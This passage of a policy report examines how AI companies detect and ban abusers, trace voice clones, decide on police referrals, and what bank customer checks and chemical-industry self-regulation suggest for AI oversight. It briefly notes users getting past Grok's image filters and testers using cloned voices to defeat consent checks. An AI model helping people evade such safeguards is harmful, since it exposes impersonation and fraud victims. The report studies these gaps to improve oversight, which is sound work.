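OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a later Russian operation, which employed local people at a supposed research centre in Latin America. The employees seem not to have known that they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of what the centre published appeared to be their own research. OpenAI could close the Russians' accounts but not the centre.

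Banned users also return. The developer of the covert platform for biologists regained access to Claude within days of the May 2026 bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned. The operators may still lose time and money with each new ban.

Some published cases concern ordinary fraud rather than espionage or propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams. In August 2026 the company banned accounts linked to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. These cases show that chatbot companies can recognise organised scammers, but they are weaker evidence that companies can recognise a lone fraudster who asks for one short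 script.

### Catches without a total

We can't calculate how often monitoring fails from these cases without knowing how many abusers it missed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. Those accounts would be about 92% of the total if 900 accounts had misused Claude in this way, but about 10% if 8,000 had.

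The companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to campaigns about American technology policy, one of which had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. That was a legitimate subject, but the company evidently did not choose it for any great harm the campaigns had done. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini, so its cases are not only ones Google caught on its own service.

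Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found seven through its own detection and investigations and two through outside tips. Operations that nobody noticed are missing from the list, so these figures don't show what share Anthropic catches. One of the two it learned about from outsiders, the Central African radio operation, was rated Category Four on a six-step scale of how far content spreads, the highest rating of any operation that Anthropic scored.

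A provider could estimate how many operations it misses by comparing its own catches with independent reports. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. Suppose a provider catches 100 operations in a year, and outsiders independently find 20. If the provider had already caught 8 of those 20, its catch rate is probably around 40%, which implies about 250 operations in total (100 ÷ 0.4). The estimated catch rate would be too high, and the total too low, if both tend to find the same conspicuous operations. Even so, these estimates would be far more informative than a list of bans.

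Systematic searches also help. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. Because such a search covers a defined group and period, Anthropic could repeat it to see whether the numbers change. However, it finds only activity that Anthropic can link to those institutions.

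The reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deal mainly with chatbots and coding tools, so they are a poor guide to monitoring at voice-cloning companies. The most useful figures those companies could publish would be how many cloned voices victims or police reported in a year, how many of those the company had already flagged, and the time between each clone's creation and the ban. A total number of banned accounts would have the same weakness as Anthropic's figure of 832.

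### Tracing the Biden robocall

When monitoring misses an abuser, the provider may still be able to trace the output. The clearest example is the Biden robocall, which voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary. After Pindrop linked the audio to ElevenLabs' software, ElevenLabs banned the responsible account within about a week of the calls.

ElevenLabs' ban did not publicly identify the organiser of the calls. The state's attorney general used telephone companies' records to trace the calls to a firm in Texas. A New Orleans magician then told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted responsibility and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. ElevenLabs' records might have led investigators to the magician, but he had made the audio for someone else. Identity checks have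 the same problem when a user acts on another person's behalf.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Tracing contributed to a large fine, but only after the calls had reached voters, and the fine was based on rules about telephone calls rather than on the voice cloning itself.

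#### Watermarks and detectors

Tracing requires software because people are bad at telling synthetic speech from real speech. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, cite a study in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In another experiment, listeners spotted about 73% of deepfakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

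A watermark helps if the provider added one when it generated the audio. It is a faint pattern that listeners can't hear, and a matching detector looks for it later. A simple watermark identifies the company, which must then search its records for the account. A more elaborate one can include a code for the account. The signed data that ElevenLabs attaches to its files doesn't help someone who hears the audio over the phone, because they never receive the file.

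A classifier needs no hidden mark, so it can also assess audio from before a company adopted watermarks. But it gives only a probability, and false alarms are again a problem when it is used to search large collections. Suppose a company's classifier recognises 90% of its own clips and wrongly flags 2% of other audio. If it scans a million clips, of which 1,000 are the company's, only about 4% of its matches will be right (900 ÷ 20,880). If investigators instead already know that a clip is synthetic, and think there is a 10% chance that this company made it, a match raises that chance to about 83% (0.09 ÷ 0.108).

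Classifiers are therefore much better at helping to trace a suspicious clip than at searching the internet for unknown ones. If the provider has kept the text its customers typed, it can confirm the match by searching that text for the words spoken in the clip. Neither method helps much with unwatermarked audio from an open-weight model. Sun and colleagues add that synthetic voice detection still lags behind detection of synthetic images and video.

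### When to tell the police

A provider that finds an abuser still has to decide whether to report them. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

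The detector and the reviewers had both identified a problem about eight months before the attack, but OpenAI did not warn the police. Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reports that, to alert them, OpenAI's rules at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the account did not meet that standard. OpenAI had set this threshold itself, whereas banks have a legal duty to send a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks criminal.

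Roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to press reports summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that has called on OpenAI to disclose more about what it knew, so its page is not neutral.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials at a previously arranged meeting the day after the attack and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. The company asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later.

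O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, set out the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer them. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered that account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

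Some of these changes came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". The company may therefore have had rules under which it would have reported the account while the attacker was still planning, or before she had begun to. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old rules. Such a review would be sensible whenever a provider lowers its threshold, because it has already found those users and may still have their conversations.

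A lower threshold also has drawbacks. OpenAI has argued that excessive reporting can cause distress, for example when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 5 belong to people who will attack somebody. If it refers 4 of those 5 and 5% of the others, the police receive about 504 reports, 4 of them about future attackers. Many people would accept 500 unnecessary inquiries for a chance of preventing 4 attacks. But the police would need enough staff to follow up the reports, and users in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

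No one can know whether a referral to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. A provider that relies on bans has to recognise a banned person each time they return, but the police could have spoken to her whichever account she was using.

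## What do bank customer checks show about identity rules?

Bank customer checks show that a law can get firms to collect identity documents, but there is little evidence that collecting them keeps criminals out. In two experiments a decade apart, researchers posed as customers who wanted to buy a company. In about a quarter of the replies, the seller asked for no identification. A related test found that banks treated risky customers almost the same as safe ones.

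Several proposals would require AI companies to check their customers as banks do. Banks have had to do this for decades, so their record is probably the best guide to what such a law would achieve.

### What a bank has to find out

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and similar firms to identify customers, assess their risk and watch their transactions. Suppose a consultancy registered in the Seychelles emails a European bank to ask for an account. An assistant writes the email, and the company's official director is a nominee, a professional stand-in who may also direct hundreds of other companies.

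The bank first has to establish that the company exists, for example from its certificate of incorporation. It then has to find the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls the company, and check that person's passport or a similar document. A genuine passport from the assistant or the nominee does not meet this requirement. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an American rule that defines a beneficial owner as anyone with substantial control of a company or at least 25% of its ownership.

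Next, the bank rates the risk. A company from a country known for corruption should face more questions than one from New Zealand. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) give the example of a person who walks into a branch with a suitcase of cash. That is legal, but the bank should ask where the money came from and report the visit to the authorities.

After a bank opens an account, it monitors the transactions and files suspicious activity reports. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that banks often have no stable definition of suspicious behaviour. A payment that looks ordinary alone may look suspicious beside others.

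Most alarms in bank customer checks are false, as they are when AI providers look for rare abuse. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites a study that put false positives above 95% in systems with fixed rules and below 3% with machine learning, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports a more modest result from a trial at the Norwegian bank DNB, where a machine-learning model halved manual reviews and caught 80% of suspicious cases.

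The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989. Governments write the standards into national law, and their regulators can fine banks that break them. The FATF assesses the governments and can blacklist a country where too many firms fail to comply.

### The case for copying banks

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. The cloud companies would also have to find these customers' real owners, keep records and report high-risk cases. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to AI tools for computer security. A developer would give defenders access after checks like banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which could cover an organisation's legal status, its security practices and the background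 of particular employees.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt the training of very powerful AI. It calls KYC (know your customer) for computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance". As an example of serious enforcement, it cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks. But the fine also shows that a large bank failed to apply the rules half a century after the United States introduced them.

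Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares three existing monitoring systems with the oversight of everyday AI use and finds bank monitoring the closest match. One lesson he draws is that firms can feasibly check customers on a very large scale, and banks have shown this. Whether the checks stop criminals is a separate question, and researchers have tested part of it directly.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

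A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account. Anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. If the firm that sells it never checks the buyer's identity, investigators will struggle to find the owner.

In 2010 and 2011, researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed almost 3,800 firms that sell shell companies. The consultants said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers randomly varied the consultants' nationality and some of the wording to see whether firms treated riskier customers differently. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart, and sent a reminder when nobody answered.

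*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results and those of a repeat in 2020–21. The 7,146 approaches in the first round produced 2,781 replies. In 616 of those (22%), the firm was willing to sell a company without any identification. In about another quarter, the firm asked for a copy of a document but did not require certification, which only partly met the standard. Altogether, about 48% of replies fell short of the rules.

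The second round involved about 5,400 approaches and had almost the same reply rate.

| What the firm did | Share of replies, 2010–11 | Share of replies, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the business | 27% | 37% |
| Asked for certified identification | 25% | 14% |
| Accepted an uncertified copy | 26% | 23% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |

The share of replies that broke the rules barely changed and was about 49% in the second round. More firms refused the business, but among those still willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30% to 40%.

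The two groups of firms differed because some had closed, others had opened, and the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time. Findley and colleagues therefore treat the apparent decline with caution. The results are still disappointing, since many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership between the two rounds.

Some of those new rules required very little proof. Britain and other European countries set up public registers in which companies had to name their real owners but did not have to provide documents. One entry in the British register named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". This is legally required self-attestation, and it has the same weakness as the ticked boxes at voice-cloning companies.

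A determined buyer could easily get past these checks by trying more firms. In 2010–11, a customer had to email about 11 firms on average, counting those that never replied, to find one that would sell an untraceable company. A decade later the average was about 10, and sending that many emails takes an afternoon.

### Twelve real companies and 5,000 banks

Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks, because an anonymous company is much more useful with a bank account. This time they registered 12 real companies and used truthful information, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. They chose the companies' locations to signal different risks. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption, Pakistan signalled terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles were typical tax havens.

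The researchers emailed each of roughly 5,000 banks three times and each of about 7,000 intermediaries once. Intermediaries are firms that sell companies and often help arrange accounts for them. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them. Others said the owner would not reveal his identity. The emails also said the company had recently done more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million in business, to test whether banks were more willing to bend the rules for a richer customer.

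Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails (22.7%). Most of the silence was probably not a polite way to turn away suspicious customers, since about 75% of banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless question about whether they served international customers. The researchers then telephoned 95 of the silent banks and could not get through to most of them.

Risk made little difference to how banks treated customers when they did reply. They refused more often when the company came from Pakistan or the owner insisted on secrecy. The rules are meant to make banks check such customers more closely, but these banks did not. Most of the other warning signs had no clear effect on refusals or requests for identification. The company's income made no difference, so greed does not seem to explain the banks' behavior. In a summary of the later journal article, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman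 (2024) write that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if they did so at all. The intermediaries were even less sensitive to risk.

The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict these results, and the scholars expected much larger differences. Findley and colleagues suggest that large organisations turn their duties into standard routines. A clerk can ask every applicant for a passport, but deciding that one consultancy is more dangerous than another takes judgement, which a checklist is designed to remove.

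The routine also missed people who used someone else as a front. In about a third of the replies requesting identification, banks did not specify that it had to belong to the company's real owner. A bank could have carefully checked the assistant's passport without learning who controlled the money.

The test shows how banks responded to warning signs at first contact. It can't show how many criminals would have obtained accounts, because some banks might have asked harder questions later in the application. But officials have also reported weak checks. A British regulator found in 2011 that more than half of the banks it surveyed had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice". In 2019, the FATF's own executive secretary said the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate".

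### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

Some of the harshest estimates come from Ronald Pol, a political scientist in New Zealand, who concludes in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted.

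Two years earlier, Pol had put the recovery rate at 0.2% of $2 trillion in criminal income, as O'Meara (2018) reported for Radio New Zealand. The rate halved between the two estimates, but much of that drop came from a higher estimate of total criminal income. The amount recovered fell only from $4 billion to $3 billion.

Estimates of the cost also vary. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, of $274.1 billion worldwide for 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. *Figuring out why money laundering wins*, from ACAMS, a professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists, gives $200 billion a year. Even $200 billion is more than 60 times the amount recovered.

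The dispute is mainly about whether recovered money is the right measure. If a trafficker gives up because no bank will take his cash, the rules have worked, but the recovery rate stays the same. In *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol (2018) himself calls the share of funds seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, and in the abstract of his 2020 paper he acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated".

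Total money laundering would be a better measure, but no one can count it. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, El Khoury (2026), a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, reviews a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough. Bullough argues that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced laundering, which remains at roughly 2% to 5% of the world economy. In a $100 trillion economy, that would be $2 trillion to $5 trillion.

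With a range this wide, the rules could be succeeding without the estimates showing it. If every dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would cover their $300 billion cost by deterring a tenth of the $3 trillion in Pol's estimate. A drop of about that size, for example from 3.3% to 3% of the world economy, is too small for any existing estimate to detect. The published figures therefore can't prove that the rules fail, but they don't support the phrase "success in finance" either.

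### Where the rules seem to have helped

Customer records are useful even when they don't prevent a crime. If a bank has a copy of the real owner's passport, investigators who later find a suspicious payment know whom to look for. Without that copy, according to Findley and colleagues, it is difficult or impossible to find the person who controls an account through a shell company. Pol's recovery rate doesn't reflect a conviction that began with such a record unless the authorities also seized money.

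The first shell-company experiment also had an encouraging result in offshore centres, where customers had to approach more than 25 firms, on average, to find one that would sell an untraceable company. The average was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and 12 in developing countries. Offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands have a reputation for secrecy, but larger countries had spent years pressing them to reform and had threatened some with sanctions.

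Findley and colleagues compared the firms' behaviour with a database of financial laws and found that firms tended to follow the identification rules more closely in places with stricter laws, although the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between places. The researchers had no measurements from before the reforms, so they can't show that offshore firms improved. Those firms may always have been more careful because foreign customers are their main business.

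Another part of the experiment makes the effect of outside pressure more plausible. Some emails to sellers mentioned international law. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that this had no significant effect overall, but *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that it made firms in tax havens more compliant. Perhaps those firms had more reason to believe that somebody would enforce the rules.

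### What carries over to AI providers

#### A duty that somebody tests

Most AI providers have no comparable legal duty to check customers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding verification regime for access to AI models and describes cloud companies' customer checks as inconsistent. The first shell-company experiment gives some idea of how much a legal duty might matter, because the United States did not regulate the firms that sell shell companies.

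American firms sent 660 replies, of which 62 (9%) asked for identification and 274 (42%) offered a company without it. Subtracting these from the worldwide totals leaves 2,121 replies from other countries. Of those, 1,356 (64%) asked for identification and 342 (16%) offered a company without it.

This comparison is rough because many other countries did not regulate these firms either, British firms did badly despite Britain's stricter laws, and American firms were less likely to reply at all. Still, the gap is very large and suggests that few firms ask for documents when no law requires them to. The voice-cloning companies that accepted an email address in 2025 behaved similarly. Consistent with this pattern, Ansari rates customer identification as a central tool under national regulation but only a supporting one under self-regulation, which can't bind companies that decline to take part.

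An unenforced law may achieve little. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. A KYC law for AI providers would probably need a similar penalty before most of them took it seriously.

Inspectors would also have to look at more than written policies. Allred and colleagues compared the FATF's official grades for countries with how firms there answered the test emails. Grades on two of the three relevant rules explained almost none of the variation in firms' behaviour, and grades on the third explained less than 4%. The FATF had largely graded laws, whereas the researchers tested firms directly by posing as customers. An inspector who read Speechify's procedures in 2026 would have found a consent script, but only a test revealed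 that the software accepted the wrong words. Regulators could easily use this method on AI providers, since opening a test account costs very little.

#### Sharing what one company knows

A bank's suspicious activity report goes to a national financial intelligence unit, which can combine it with reports from other banks. The Egmont Group links 166 of these units. Ansari argues that the system copes with criminals who move money across borders only because of this kind of cooperation.

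AI companies share some information, but they generally choose what to share and with whom. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political operation in Kenya. A common reporting centre would be one of the most useful things to copy from banking. It could identify a fraudster who clones a voice at one company and writes the script at another, without doing enough at either to look suspicious. But it would also hold sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong. Egan and Heim say the US government would also need to explain how companies can share such information without breaking competition law.

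#### A payment and a copy

Successful criminals usually need banks, which gives banks an advantage that AI providers lack. Large amounts of cash are bulky and conspicuous, so criminals who want to spend or move their profits must eventually put them into the financial system. Someone who misuses AI may need a provider only once, or never if an open-weight model is good enough.

When money moves between banks, both banks also keep a record, so the authorities may still recover the money if they discover the crime late. But people can copy a voice clip many times without the provider's knowledge, and seizing one copy doesn't remove the others.

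Scale also makes some financial crime easier to detect than some AI misuse. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums. But someone depositing $1 million this way needs at least 100 payments, which gives the bank a pattern to find. A telephone fraudster may make only one short request to an AI model, which no threshold could separate from ordinary use.

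The banking model suits AI abuse better when the abuser needs continuing access. Hackers who use a chatbot for weeks, or companies that copy a model through millions of exchanges, leave a long record. But they can split their work between accounts. Egan and Heim expect the same problem with limits on computing power and want cloud companies to look for single customers who pose as several.

#### A name without a motive

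Identity checks don't show a bank or an AI provider what a customer intends to do. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted material. It also warns of "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity", and of people who share or fake their credentials. People who pass document checks on behalf of account resellers play a similar role to nominee directors. To learn from banks' mistakes, a provider should therefore ask who will use the account and who is paying for it, as well as checking the document holder's identity.

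AI providers often have better evidence of intent than banks do. A bank sees that a customer sent $5,000 to somebody, whereas a chatbot company can see what the customer asked for. But the bank experiment is a reason not to rely on staff to weigh such evidence customer by customer, because banks received clear signs of risk in the opening email and mostly responded as usual.

The experiment suggests that large firms are better at following fixed requirements than at judging individual customers. A law requiring AI providers to "assess the risk" of each customer might produce the same tick-box routine. A rule like Wybitul's proposal, which specifies the proof customers must give for access to each dangerous ability, would be easier for staff to apply and for inspectors to test. It would suit hazardous biology or advanced hacking tools better than voice cloning, where the speaker needs protection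 and checking the customer's passport can't establish whether the speaker agreed.

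## Why do some companies keep up safeguards when others do not?

Companies tend to keep up a safeguard when misuse would damage their reputation, lose them a payment service or get them fined. Much of the harm from generative AI falls on people who have never dealt with the provider, so many providers have little commercial reason to prevent it. Evidence from AI companies and the chemical industry suggests that voluntary promises do little to change this unless somebody outside the industry can check whether companies keep them and punish those that don't.

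### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose 10,000 new customers a month pay a voice-cloning company $5 each, and a strict consent check would put off 5% of them. The check would cost the company $2,500 a month in lost sales. If it prevented ten frauds of $5,000 each a month, it would save the victims $50,000, or 20 times as much. But the company would receive none of that money, and a competitor without a check might pick up the 500 lost customers.

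The victims can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, since few of them are its customers.

A provider has a much stronger incentive to maintain safeguards when misuse harms the provider itself. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational and start-up accounts after rivals used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It had a commercial reason to do this, regardless of any concern for others.

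Concern for reputation can protect outsiders too, but it matters more to large firms. If ChatGPT undressed people in photos on request, OpenAI would risk losing schools and businesses that pay for its other services. A small nudify site has no good reputation to lose, and its owner can reopen it under another name. Large firms don't always keep up safeguards, however. xAI was also well known, and Grok usually complied with requests that three large rivals refused.

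Some companies advertise uses that a careful competitor would forbid. Speechify's tick box ruled out cloning the voices of celebrities and politicians, but the Consumer Federation of America reports in its complaint that the company promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses such as pranks and told customers on its website that they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

### The case for leaving it to companies

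Supporters of self-governance argue that companies can act faster than legislators. xAI first restricted Grok's public account 11 days after it learned that users were getting past the filters. That was slow for the people in the pictures, but the European Union's ban on such systems took effect about 11 months later.

Companies also know more about their products than outsiders do. They can see which requests get past a filter and test a correction before releasing it. They can also fit the safeguard to the product. A spoken consent statement makes sense for voice cloning but not for photo editing, and a law that prescribed one method for both would soon be out of date. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal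 risk. Banks' routine treatment of risky customers shows why it matters that companies can pursue those other goals.

Firms in an industry may also have a shared interest in good behaviour. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry rather than on the firm responsible. One firm's scandal can bring regulation for all of them, so careful firms have a reason to help careless ones improve. But because the costs are shared, each firm also has a reason to leave the effort to others.

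### The case against

Competition can weaken voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. It rates the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI as "strained" on only one dimension and better on the rest. These ratings are judgements and do not measure harm.

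Critics also argue that the least careful firm sets the level of protection, as it did when testers used one company's clones to pass another's consent check. This argument is convincing when many companies sell much the same product, but less so when one company offers something its rivals can't, as X did when Grok posted edited pictures directly into public conversations. In such cases, one company's decision can protect many people.

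### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to protect their models from theft, mark AI-generated audio and images, and have outsiders test the models. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for monitoring whether they kept them.

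Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

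| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that made such models |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model files from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The score for marking is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full credit. For theft protection, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators each, for a maximum of 10 out of 48 (21%).

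The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged roughly 40%. This fits the idea that reputation matters more to prominent firms, but large firms may also score higher because they employ more people to write safety documents. The researchers counted only published evidence, so a company could score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't publish what it did. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse.

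The study can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish, perhaps after six months, what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. The signatories include neither xAI nor any of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, so even perfect compliance would not have changed the weakest safeguards in those tests.

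### Promises that companies rewrite

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks rather than cloned voices or fake nudes, but they provide a rare record of how companies' promises change.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. A bigger problem was that many promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

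*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared each commitment across successive versions of the frameworks. Of 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance, 230 (75%) had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version reduced this to an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention it.

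The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, about 48% of all changes loosened or removed something. Companies were therefore adding promises while weakening old ones, and they were more open about the additions. When companies published an account of their changes, they did not specifically identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 62% of the additions and 52% of the strengthenings.

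Language models did most of the initial classification, and Zhu alone settled the disputed cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two other models also classified most changes in a sample as weakenings. A company may sensibly weaken a commitment, for example by dropping a test that turned out to be useless. Supporters count this freedom to adjust as a strength of self-governance, but it also lets a company abandon a promise when it becomes expensive.

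Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. In the revisions Zhu traced, companies' accounts omitted 60% of changes before that date and 67% afterwards. There were too few revisions to attribute the increase to the law, but they show no sign that the law helped. A company can explain in general terms why it revised a document without listing what it removed, so Zhu proposes that the law require a list of removals.

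### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-governance on a large scale long before AI companies did. Its reputation had suffered in the 1980s, mainly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Over the decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

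In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and for the first decade the association expelled none of them for failing to follow the code.

#### The test by King and Lenox

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether an industry code could work without penalties. They describe three ways it might. Executives could shame laggards at meetings, companies could come to see pollution differently, and good performers could teach the others. But a company could also join for the good publicity, change nothing, and become harder to distinguish from its cleaner competitors.

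US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers had data of a kind that hardly exists for AI misuse. They used reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then compared the prediction with its actual releases to see whether members of the scheme improved faster than non-members.

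Companies were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members were also dirtier than other companies in the same branches, so membership was a sign that a company had a reputation to protect, but not that it was clean.

After joining the scheme, members improved no faster than non-members. Some analyses found that they improved more slowly, but King and Lenox are cautious about this result because it was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The trade association could truthfully have reported great progress, and only the comparison with non-members suggested that its code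 was not the reason. An AI provider that reports falling abuse after introducing a safeguard needs a similar comparison to show that the safeguard caused the fall.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The rest of the industry also began to improve faster after 1990, and the scheme might have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it.

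#### Later studies

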